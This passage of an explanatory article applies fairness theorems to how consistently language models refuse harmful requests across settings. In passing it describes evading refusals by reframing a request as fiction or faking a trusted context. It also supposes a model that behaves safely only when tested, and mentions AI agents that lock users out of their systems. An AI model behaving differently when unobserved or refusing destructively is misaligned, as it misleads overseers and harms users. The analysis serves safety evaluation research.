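# What Research on Fairness Constraints Teaches about Making AI Safety Behavior Independent of Context

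## Background: refusal, fairness criteria and the mathematics they share

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests when answering would help someone do serious harm. Developers usually want a model to refuse the same requests in every setting. For example, someone who asks for a working computer virus should get the same answer in a plain chat, a role-play, a coding tool or a safety test. In practice the answer can change with the setting, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

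Algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science, deals with a problem of the same form. It usually studies classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. The decision should depend on whether the applicant is likely to repay, not on a protected attribute such as sex or race. Fairness researchers have proved limits on what such a requirement can achieve, measured how much it reduces accuracy, and found that several ways of enforcing it fail. Many of their formulas can be applied to refusal by changing only "sex" to "context" and "reject the applicant" to "refuse the request", though it is less obvious that their results still hold.

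### How a model learns to refuse, and how it errs

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal comes mostly from a second stage, called post-training. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and real help if it is harmless. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to adjust the language model toward answers with high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

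Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe this kind of training as the standard way to align language models with what people want. But they note that it typically scores each prompt in isolation, so nothing pushes the model to respond consistently when the same request is worded differently. A model can then earn high rewards by relying on surface features that happen to accompany harmful requests in the training data, and it may comply with a harmful request that lacks them.

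In deployed products, a refusal is usually either a message from the model declining to help or a block by separate safeguard software, which stops the exchange and notifies the user. In the forum post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) argues that AI systems should refuse only in these two ways, and objects to AI agents that go further, for instance by locking users out of their own systems. A message and a block both leave the user without the requested help, so one symbol can represent either.

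A model can err by complying with a harmful request, which is a missed harm, or by refusing a harmless one, which is a wrongful refusal (many researchers say "over-refusal"). Measuring only one of these errors is nearly useless. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis points out in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals of harmful requests counted. Its Safety Index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. The first version leaves out areas where context matters a lot, such as data privacy, so it covers only requests for which a fixed answer is easiest to defend.

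Context here means anything about the setting or wording of a request other than what is being requested. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbor's email account, and the chatbot declines. The same person tries again, now claiming to be writing a crime novel in which a character does this, and the chatbot lists the steps. The context has changed, but the person wants the same information and can do the same thing with it.

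### Notation and a running example

Four symbols are enough to state the problem for both refusal and lending. They come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which used them for programs that classify text.

| Symbol | Refusal | Lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | the whole prompt, with its setting | the application file |
| Y | 1 if the request is harmful, 0 if harmless | 1 if the applicant would default, 0 if not |
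| Z | the context | the protected attribute |
| f(X) | 1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies | 1 if the lender rejects, 0 if it accepts |

A developer cannot simply withhold Z, because it affects X, as when the instructions at the top of a prompt mention a security company or the prose has the tone of a role-play. Wang and colleagues likewise write each prompt as a function of an underlying intent and a context. Y depends on what the person would do with the answer, which the words alone may not show. Two people can type an identical sentence, one to protect a network and the other to break into it. Even an excellent reader of prompts will therefore make some mistakes, just as a lender with a complete file cannot be sure who will default.

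In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000 computer security questions from a public chat and 1,000 from a security firm's internal workspace. In the chat, 400 questions (40%) are harmful and 600 are harmless. In the workspace, 100 (10%) are harmful and 900 are harmless. The percentages are the base rates of harmful questions in the two contexts.

### Four meanings of "does not depend on context"

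The loosest way to read the demand is that the model should refuse equally often everywhere. This is *independence*, also known as demographic parity:

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = chat) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = workspace)

The left side is the probability of a refusal given that the question came from the chat. A shorter way to write the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

In the example, independence requires equal refusal rates in the chat and the workspace, even though the chat has more harmful questions. A model that never erred would refuse 400 questions in the chat and 100 in the workspace, which violates independence. If it instead refused 250 in each, it would answer at least 150 harmful questions in the chat and refuse at least 150 harmless ones in the workspace. Independence also does not restrict which questions the model refuses within each setting. A model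 that refused the 250 worst questions in the chat and a random quarter of all questions in the workspace would satisfy independence while missing about 75 of the workspace's 100 harmful questions.

Independence makes more sense as a test than as a rule for live traffic. When a tester sends the same questions in both contexts, the share of harmful questions is equal, so a gap in refusal rates larger than chance would produce must come from the context.

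For groups with different base rates, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion they called equalized odds. The more general name is *separation*. It compares like with like, harmful requests with harmful ones and harmless with harmless:

P(f(X) = 1 | Y = y, Z = chat) = P(f(X) = 1 | Y = y, Z = workspace), for y = 0 and y = 1

In short form this is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. With y = 1 the equation makes the rate of missed harm equal across contexts, and with y = 0 it does the same for the rate of wrongful refusal. A model that refuses 90% of harmful questions and 5% of harmless ones in both places satisfies it:

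| | Harmful, refused | Harmful, missed | Harmless, refused | All refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat (400 harmful, 600 harmless) | 360 | 40 | 30 | 390 |
| Workspace (100 harmful, 900 harmless) | 90 | 10 | 45 | 135 |

The overall refusal rates are 39% and 13.5%. Separation allows this gap because it comes entirely from the different mix of questions. An error-free model always satisfies separation, as Hardt, Price and Srebro note, but a model that is accurate only for the majority group does not. If a developer had trained refusal mainly on plain chat messages, and the model missed many more harmful requests in the workspace, it would fail even with good average accuracy.

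*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) states both criteria in a stricter form. It applies them to the probability a model predicts, before a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. A model therefore cannot meet the criteria merely because someone picked a convenient threshold.

*Calibration* applies only to such numbers. Let S(X) be a risk score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that a request is harmful. Safeguard software that screens prompts can produce one. The score is calibrated by context if, for every value s and every context z,

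P(Y = 1 | S(X) = s, Z = z) = s

So 30% of the chat questions that score 0.3 are harmful, and the same holds in the workspace. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses that calibration by group is a property of the score, regardless of the decision based on it. Two companies could use the same calibrated score, with one refusing requests at a threshold of 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

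Suppose a common question, how to scan a network for open ports, gives no clue to intent, so that it is harmful exactly as often as the average question in its context. Its calibrated score is then 0.4 in the chat and 0.1 in the workspace. Software that could not tell the two contexts apart would have to give it the same score in both. If the contexts have equal traffic, the best single score is 0.25, which is right for the pooled questions but too low for the chat and too high for the workspace. Calibration by context may therefore require a system to use the context, even though it is listed as a way to be independent of context.

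The first three criteria describe large collections of cases. *Counterfactual invariance* is about one case at a time. Write X(z) for the prompt that would have arrived if the context had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Then the condition is

f(X(chat)) = f(X(workspace))

for every request, apart from exceptions so rare that their total probability is zero. With more than two contexts it must hold for every pair. Veitch and colleagues wanted to formalize a kind of test that engineers already ran, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and seeing whether a program still rates the review as positive. When Z is a protected attribute, the same condition goes by the name of counterfactual fairness.

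Under this condition, a model that refuses the port-scanning question in the chat must also refuse it in the workspace. Decisions based on the calibrated scores of 0.4 and 0.1 can violate the condition, because a refusal threshold between those scores would change the decision when the question moved. Separation doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance either. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful questions in each place, but it misses requests for phishing emails in the chat and requests for password crackers in the workspace. Its error rates are equal, yet it answers the phishing request in the chat and refuses it in the workspace.

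Counterfactual invariance is easier to check for refusal than for lending. Veitch and colleagues note that it can't be checked directly from ordinary data, which never contain both versions of a case. A bank, for example, has no record of the same applicant living as a different sex. But someone testing a language model can write both versions of a prompt. Consistency training uses such pairs to train a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain version. Where pairs are missing, researchers use independence or separation instead, and which of the two is appropriate depends on what causes what in the data.

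### Groups and environments

The comparison between contexts and protected groups is older than the work on refusal. It came from domain generalization, a neighboring field whose researchers try to train models that keep working on data from sources not seen in training. They call each source, such as one hospital's X-rays or one camera's photographs, an environment. By 2020 fairness researchers had borrowed some of the field's techniques for making a prediction statistically independent of its source. *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) compares the two fields. It uses one variable, e, for a person's group in fairness and for the environment in domain generalization, and lists methods from both fields by the statistic that each method equalizes or optimizes across the values of e. Several of the methods are very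 similar. For example, a penalty that other researchers had designed to help models generalize also reduces differences in calibration between groups.

In one of their examples, a hospital serves two populations during an epidemic. At first most patients from population 1 are sick and most from population 2 are well, so a classifier can get good results by detecting which population an image comes from. Later the disease moves, and the pattern reverses. The classifier may now do worse than chance, and its errors fall along demographic lines. Its reliance on population has made it both fail to generalize and become unfair. A model that learned to refuse less whenever a prompt looked like the security firm's workspace would be vulnerable in the same way if an attacker obtained an employee's login.

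Creager and colleagues also adapted a technique from fairness research, where some methods protect the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to which group. They used the idea to find environments that nobody had labeled. Their test used images of handwritten digits, colored so that color predicted the right answer in training and mostly predicted the wrong one in testing. A model with ordinary training scored 86.3% on the training images and 13.8% on the test images. An existing method that received the environment labels scored 65.5% on the test images, and their method scored 68.4% without the labels. Deliberate noise in the answers capped the achievable score at about 75%. This is a toy problem with one obvious false cue, and prompts contain far subtler ones. Creager and colleagues also warn against treating discrimination purely as a matter of errors on new data, because some unfairness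 enters earlier, when someone defines the task or collects the dataset. The warning applies to refusal too, because equal error rates measured against Y are of little use if the people who label requests as harmful get Y wrong.

Later work made parts of the connection exact. Makar and D'Amour studied the detection of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. They proved that, under certain assumptions about cause and effect, a model that satisfies separation keeps the same average loss when the link between disease and sex changes, provided the overall share of sick patients stays the same. The running example shows why. The model in the table above misses 50 of the 500 harmful questions. If the base rates swap, so that 100 of the harmful questions come from the chat and 400 from the workspace, it still misses 50, because it misses 10% in both. A model that violates separation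 by missing 2% of harmful questions in the chat and 42% in the workspace also misses 50 at first (8 plus 42), but after the swap it misses 170 (2 plus 168).

*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) defines environments directly by sensitive attributes, so that fairness means comparable performance across environments. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to language models, treating the different wordings and formats of one request as the environments. They define a safe model as one whose behavior stays stable across them.

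### Which results carry over?

Although fairness criteria and refusal share a formula, not every fairness result transfers to refusal. Theorems from the fairness literature apply to any decision that meets their assumptions, so they hold for refusal wherever it meets them. Experimental findings come from particular datasets, models and training methods, and somebody has to check them again on language models.

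In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a theorem using groups, scores and the number of people in each group who have the predicted outcome. The proof is the same whether that outcome is a crime, a loan default or a harmful request.

In their study of chest X-rays, Makar and D'Amour prove that separation protects a model against shifting base rates. They also found empirically that methods built for robustness often achieved separation better than methods that aimed at it directly. That finding comes from one medical task, so it gives developers of language models a reason to try the same approach but no assurance that it will work.

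Even the theorem needs care when applied to refusal, because it assumes that harm and context leave largely separate traces in the input, as pneumonia and sex plausibly do in an X-ray. Phrasing a harmful request as fiction may change the signs of harm as well as add signs of fiction. Makar and D'Amour also assume that, for a model to learn the right behavior, its training data must include every combination of label and group it will encounter in use. The security firm would therefore need training data that includes harmful questions from inside the workspace, where only one question in ten is harmful.

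## Proofs about base rates: what equal treatment across contexts costs

Harmful requests are more common in some contexts than in others. Several theorems from the fairness literature show how such a difference limits any rule of equal treatment. The theorems apply regardless of a model's internals or training, because they require only a decision or a risk score, a true label for each case, and two groups with different base rates. Refusal meets these conditions wherever people can agree on which requests are harmful.

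Engineers have applied this reasoning to the removal of social media posts, but nobody appears to have published work applying the theorems to refusals by language models. The figures below for the public chat and the security firm's workspace are therefore derived from the theorems, not measured.

### Equal refusal rates force errors

Independence requires a model to refuse equally often in both contexts. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the error rates in the two contexts must then add up to at least the difference between the base rates. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of requests in a context that are harmful. Let r be the share that the model refuses, and e the share that it gets wrong, either by refusing a harmless request or by complying with a harmful one. Subscript 1 stands for the chat and 2 for the workspace.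 The proof has three steps.

1. In either context, r − p equals the share of requests that the model wrongly refuses minus the share that it wrongly answers. The error rate e is the sum of the same two shares. A difference between two such shares can't exceed their sum, so |r − p| ≤ e.
2. Independence makes the refusal rates equal, so r₁ = r₂ = r.
3. The distance from p₁ to p₂ is no longer than the route through r. Therefore |p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₂| ≤ e₁ + e₂.

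In the running example, the base rates are 0.40 and 0.10, so the two contexts' error rates must sum to at least 0.30, and at least one of them must be 0.15 or higher.

No better bound is possible, because some models reach this one exactly. Suppose a model can tell perfectly which questions are harmful but has to refuse equally often in the chat and the workspace. If it refuses 250 questions in each, as in the background example, its error rate is 15% in both. If it refuses 400 in each, it makes no errors in the chat and refuses 300 harmless questions in the workspace. The two error rates add up to 0.30 in both cases.

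The second case also shows a limit of the theorem, which counts missed harms and wrongful refusals as equally bad and doesn't require a model to miss any harm. A developer who worries mainly about missed harm could satisfy independence by refusing a third of the workspace's harmless questions. The workspace's errors could also be hard to see in an overall average. If the workspace supplied only 1% of all traffic, its 30% error rate would add just 0.3 percentage points to the total.

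Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for refusal rates that are close but unequal:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − |r₁ − r₂|

Each percentage point of difference in refusal rates therefore lowers the minimum error by 0.01. If the model is allowed to refuse ten percentage points more often in the chat than in the workspace, the minimum falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A similar inequality applies to models whose representation, the internal numbers from which the network computes its output, hides the context. The more alike the representations of the two contexts are, the higher the minimum error.

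To test the theory, they trained a network on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. A second network was trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer, and the first network was penalized when those predictions were correct. Without the penalty, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 18.9 points, and the error rates for the two groups summed to 27.5%. A moderate penalty closed most of the gap, cutting it to 3.2 points, and raised the sum of the errors only to 29.5%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0%. The theoretical minimum for the sum was about 17% in both penalized runs, well below the actual errors, so the theorem gives little indication of how much error a particular training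 method will add.

A developer can't avoid the problem by replacing yes-or-no decisions with finer scores. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the bound to numerical predictions. If scores have the same distribution in two groups, the groups' average absolute errors sum to at least the difference between their true averages. Suppose human raters grade the severity of requests from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.3 in one context and 0.1 in another. If a severity score has the same distribution in both contexts, its average absolute errors in the two must sum to at least 0.2. This holds even when the inputs contain enough information for a perfect prediction, so the loss comes from the requirement of equal distributions.

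### When error rates come out similar

Zhao and Gordon paired their bound with a positive result. The difference between the error rates in two contexts is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the noise, meaning the share of requests that even the best possible rule for each context gets wrong, added over both contexts;
- the distance between the two sets of inputs, meaning the largest difference in probability that the contexts give to any collection of prompts;
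- the disagreement between the best rule for one context and the best rule for the other, meaning the share of requests that they would decide differently.

If a model's representation looks the same in both contexts, the second quantity is zero. If the best decisions are also nearly the same and the labels contain little noise, the model will make errors at similar rates in both contexts. Hiding the context can therefore help equalize accuracy, even though it raises the minimum total error when base rates differ.

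However, the result guarantees much less when base rates are far apart. By the same triangle inequality, the three quantities sum to at least the difference in base rates. That is 0.30 in the running example, so the theorem would allow error rates of 2% in the chat and 32% in the workspace. The census experiment fits this, since the difference between the error rates for men and women stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points at every strength of the penalty. The guarantee is most useful when someone writes the same requests into two settings, because the base rates are then equal.

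### Calibrated scores cannot treat both kinds of request alike

The theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* concerns software that gives each request a probability of being harmful. It considers three conditions:

- Calibration in each context, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the negative class, so that harmless requests get the same average score in both contexts.
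- Balance for the positive class, so that harmful requests get the same average score in both contexts.

The two balance conditions are a version of separation for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Their proof starts from a consequence of calibration. If 50 chat questions have a score of 0.3, calibration means that 15 of them are harmful, and their scores also add up to 15. Adding over all the possible scores, the total score in a context equals its number of harmful requests. Now let x be the average score of harmless requests and y the average score of harmful ones. Balance makes x and y the same in both contexts, which gives one equation for the chat and one for the workspace:

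600x + 400y = 400

900x + 100y = 100

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every harmless request must score 0 and every harmful one must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the contexts had equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. For example, scoring every request at the base rate would satisfy all three conditions but be useless for deciding what to refuse.

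Perfect prediction is impossible for refusal, because two people can type the same sentence for different purposes. Equal base rates are rare in live traffic, but a tester can create them by sending the same requests in both contexts. The same score can therefore pass all three checks in a matched test and fail at least one in live traffic.

The theorem also has an approximate form, in which scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human reviewers who assign probabilities and to systems, whether or not they know the group. Independence, which requires the same distribution of scores in both contexts, is incompatible with calibration here because a calibrated score must average 0.40 in the chat and 0.10 in the workspace.

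### The same conflict for yes-or-no refusals

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for decisions without scores while studying a dispute over COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

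Northpointe's measure is called precision, which for refusal is the share of refusals that were correct. Chouldechova's formula relates precision to the base rate and the two error rates, and we can derive it by counting. Suppose pN of N requests are harmful. Let m be the missed harm rate and v the precision.

1. The model correctly refuses pN(1 − m) requests.
2. These make up a share v of all its refusals, so it refuses pN(1 − m)/v requests in total.
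3. A share 1 − v of the refusals is wrong, which makes pN(1 − m)(1 − v)/v wrongful refusals.
4. There are (1 − p)N harmless requests. Dividing by that number gives the rate:

wrongful refusal rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If precision and the rate of missed harm are the same in two contexts, only the first factor can differ, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose that in both the chat and the workspace, 80% of refusals are right and the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful questions. The wrongful refusal rate is then 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 15% in the chat and 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 2.5% in the workspace. A person with a harmless question is six times as likely to be refused in the chat as in the workspace, although refusals are equally reliable in both.

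Equalizing the error rates instead makes precision unequal. The model in the background example refuses 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless questions in every context, but 92% of its refusals are correct in the chat (360 of 390) and only 67% in the workspace (90 of 135). Employees of the security firm could complain that a third of the refusals they see are mistakes, and the developer could correctly answer that the model refuses their harmless questions at the same rate as everyone else's.

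For COMPAS, the formula accounts for much of what ProPublica found. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and the rate of missed reoffenders were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The software also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a mathematical explanation of the disparity doesn't justify the harm. When a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are more likely to receive that penalty if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

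### Refusal rates in tests and in use

The largest difference in base rates is usually between a safety test and real use. Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, while in ordinary traffic harmful requests may be rare. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones everywhere, and can't tell whether it is in a test. In a test set that is half harmful it refuses

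0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%

of the prompts. In traffic that is 1% harmful it refuses

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%.

The refusal rate is eight times as high in the test, although the model treats every request the same way in both places, so the gap is not evidence that the model recognizes tests. Equal refusal rates would be more alarming, because a model that refused 47.5% of requests outside the test would be refusing at least 46.9% of the harmless ones.

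A total refusal rate can also hide a difference in behavior. If this model stopped refusing harmful requests altogether outside tests, its refusal rate in use would fall only from 5.85% to 4.95%. A small change in the mix of topics could cause the same drop. To detect the failure, someone would have to label a sample of live requests and calculate the missed harm rate separately.

Published error rates allow the same calculation for real safety filters. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, LR-Guard missed 4.5% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe ones, with a precision of 95.0%. By Chouldechova's formula, these figures imply that about 44% of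 the prompts were unsafe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two other filters on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama-Guard-3-1B also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma-2B.

The table shows what these error rates would produce in a test that is 50% harmful and in traffic that is 1% harmful. It uses 98% for the two medical filters.

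| Filter | Blocked in the test | Blocked in traffic | Correct blocks in the test | Correct blocks in traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical (90% and 5%) | 47.5% | 5.9% | 95% | 15% |
| LR-Guard | 49.8% | 4.9% | 96% | 19% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 52.2% | 7.3% | 94% | 13% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49.7% | 2.3% | 99% | 43% |

At least 94% of each filter's blocks are correct in the test, but most blocks by all four filters are mistakes in traffic, where the wrongful refusal rate matters far more than the last few points of missed harm. The traffic columns probably overstate LR-Guard's false alarms, because XSTest uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Ordinary harmless requests should trigger fewer.

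Researchers who can't match the requests in two settings can correct for differences in the mix afterward. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this when comparing how often 21 open-weight language models refused prompts about different demographic groups, because some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts than others. For each group, they averaged the refusal rates for toxic and benign prompts, weighting each rate by that type's share of the whole benchmark. The result estimates how often a model would refuse prompts about that group if every group had the same mix.

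In the running example, a quarter of all questions are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of harmful questions and 5% of harmless ones. Its corrected refusal rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 26.25% in both contexts, and the raw gap between 39% and 13.5% disappears. In the study, the correction was far smaller, at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken.

Such a correction depends on accurate labels. Hasan and Biswas used two of the 21 models to judge the answers. The judges' labels matched closely for refusals of benign prompts but much less for harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% by one judge's labels and 1.12% by the other's. Comparing missed harm between a test and live use therefore requires the same judge for both, because a change of judge could look like a tenfold change in behavior.

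### Which criterion moderators have kept

Because the criteria conflict, people who build and audit these systems have to choose among them, and they have chosen differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating the fairness of generative models, uses a form of independence. Its sample rule flags a model if the refusal rates for two groups differ by more than 0.10. The 90% and 5% model would fail on the traffic in the running example, where its refusal rates differ by 0.255. It would pass if both contexts received the same questions, so the rule is sound only for matched prompts.

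*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) gives more weight to calibration. If a toxicity score of 0.7 means different things for comments about different groups, any single removal threshold is biased. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness because they conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ.

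*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account from practice. It describes how a team at Facebook examined systems such as one that removes bullying posts. It notes that base rates often differ between groups in content moderation, and it compares thresholds instead of error rates. Suppose a missed violation is c times as harmful as a wrongful removal. If a post has probability q of breaking the rules, leaving it up has an expected harm of cq, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − q. Removal has the lower expected harm when q is above 1/(1 + c). This threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, so if errors are equally harmful for every group, every group should have the same threshold.

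They illustrate the conflict with a hypothetical cancer that affects 26% of female and 22% of male patients. If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, the best policy is to treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. This policy misses 22% of the cancers in women and 43% of those in men, because a larger share of the men with cancer are in low-risk categories. Closing that gap would mean treating men whose risk is too low to justify chemotherapy, or not treating women whose risk is high enough. At least one group would be worse off and neither would benefit.

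A single threshold can make refusals depend heavily on context. The port-scanning question from the background example is harmful 40% of the time in the chat and 10% of the time in the workspace. Suppose each context receives it 100 times, and a missed harm is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

| Policy | Cost in the chat | Cost in the workspace | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse in both | 60 | 90 | 150 |
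| Answer in both | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Refuse in the chat, answer in the workspace | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The third policy has the lowest loss, but it gives different answers to the same words. Requiring one answer raises the loss by at least 50. That increase may be justified, because the calculation assumes that users can't fake the context. Bakalar and colleagues were deciding about posts from users Facebook could identify, whereas anyone can begin a prompt by claiming to work for a security firm. If attackers learned which context gets the lenient answer, they would claim that context, and the 10% base rate would rise.

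### Separation alone is possible, at a price

The impossibility theorems rule out combinations of criteria. Separation by itself is always achievable, and causal arguments can favor it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* gives a way to impose separation on a finished classifier without retraining, by using a separate threshold for each group and, where thresholds aren't enough, randomizing some decisions.

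Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful questions and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones in the chat, but catches 80% and wrongly refuses 10% in the workspace. Nobody can improve the workspace figures without better data, so the method worsens the chat figures to match. In the chat, the system follows the filter for about 82% of questions and, regardless of content, refuses 6% and answers 12%. This brings the chat rates to 80% and 10%, so separation holds. Errors in the chat double from 70 to 140 per 1,000 questions with no gain in the workspace, which fairness researchers call levelling down.

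Hardt, Price and Srebro measured the price in lending, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. They calculated the profit of a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. As a share of the profit without any fairness rule, it came to

- 99.3% with one threshold for everyone;
- 92.8% if people who would repay had an equal chance of a loan in every group (a weaker criterion called equal opportunity);
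- 80.2% with separation;
- 69.8% with independence.

Separation cost the lender about 20% because it forced the system to classify everyone as inaccurately as the group it predicted worst. Equal opportunity restricts only one kind of error, doesn't require random decisions and cost about a third as much. For refusals, the equivalent would be to equalize missed harm across contexts and let wrongful refusals vary, or the reverse. These figures come from one lending dataset and can't be used to predict how much performance a language model would lose.

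Random decisions are also a worse idea for refusal than for lending, because a chatbot user can resend a prompt immediately, while a rejected borrower can't apply again a minute later. If a system refuses a borderline request 70% of the time at random, someone who sends it four times has a 76% chance of getting an answer. Improving the filter in the weaker context is safer. It also fits the aim of Hardt, Price and Srebro, who designed the criterion partly to give whoever builds the classifier a reason to collect better data on badly predicted groups.

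Zhao and Gordon later applied the same idea in training, with Coston and one other researcher, in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). Their method makes the groups' representations alike only among cases with the same true label. The model should represent harmful chat questions like harmful workspace questions, and likewise for harmless questions, but the share of harmful questions may differ between the two contexts. They proved that perfect alignment of this kind gives separation and reduces the minimum total error from the earlier bound to zero.

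They also proved that the groups' decision rates can then differ by no more than the base rates do. The difference in refusal rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. In the running example this is 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.255, the gap between refusal rates of 39% and 13.5%. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off than earlier methods on a balanced dataset. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method to equalize accuracy between groups, but it made predictions less useful overall.

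### How much approximate equality helps

A second reply to the impossibility results is that nobody needs exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how many classifiers become acceptable if each measure may differ between groups by a small tolerance t. They first required similar accuracy, missed harm and wrongful refusal rates (in the terms used here). If the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy these requirements is

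4t/d − 4t²/d²

For the chat and the workspace, d is 0.30. A tolerance of 5 points allows 56% of the pairs, and 1 point allows 13%. The model with rates of 90% and 5% qualifies at 5 points because its accuracy differs by 1.5 points, from 93% in the chat to 94.5% in the workspace.

Chouldechova's formula involves precision instead of accuracy. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for when that conflict can be resolved, so they used a computer to count the solutions on a grid. With no tolerance, solutions existed only when base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 points, many solutions existed as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more accurate classifiers had more solutions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on work of this kind to argue that theoretical conflicts between criteria need not delay building responsible AI systems.

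For the chat and the workspace, a solution exists if the filter is good enough. If its precision is 95% in the chat and 90% in the workspace, and it misses 10% of harmful questions in both, it wrongly refuses 3.2% of harmless questions in the chat and 1.1% in the workspace. Each of the three measures then differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two contexts. But the filter still refuses harmless questions almost three times as often in the chat, because a tolerance in percentage points allows large ratios when the rates are small.

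Approximate equality is much harder to achieve when harm is rare. Bell and colleagues found the most solutions when both base rates were near 50% and fewer when both were low, even when the difference between them was the same. Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful but only 1% are in use, and the model again misses 10% of harmful requests in both. To keep precision and the wrongful refusal rate within 5 points between the two, the model could wrongly refuse only about one in 1,000 harmless requests in use. LR-Guard's wrongful refusal rate on XSTest was forty times that.

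Their experiments on real data support the same conclusion. They used five datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and other subjects, and checked whether any selection of people met all three requirements without losing precision. Such a selection existed for most combinations of task and group, but not for the Ukrainian language exam, even though the base rates of 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys differed by only 6.4 points. Because the check used the true outcomes to find selections, it proved that suitable decisions existed, but not that a model could learn to make them from the information available at the time.

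## Proofs about cause and effect: which form of invariance to ask for

The base-rate theorems rule out some combinations of criteria but give no reason to prefer any one criterion. Causal reasoning can supply a reason if the developer's aim is counterfactual invariance, meaning the same decision on a request in every context. Developers can't test for that directly with ordinary logs, but they can use the logs to check whether a model satisfies independence, separation or calibration. In many situations counterfactual invariance implies one of these three criteria, and which one depends on what caused what in the data.

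### Two causal graphs

Veitch and colleagues compare two situations. In one, the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review (X) and vote on whether it was helpful (Y), so a different review would have received different votes. In the other, the label causes the text. A moviegoer decides how many stars a film deserves (Y) and then writes a review (X) to explain the rating. Editing the review afterward would not change what the moviegoer thought of the film.

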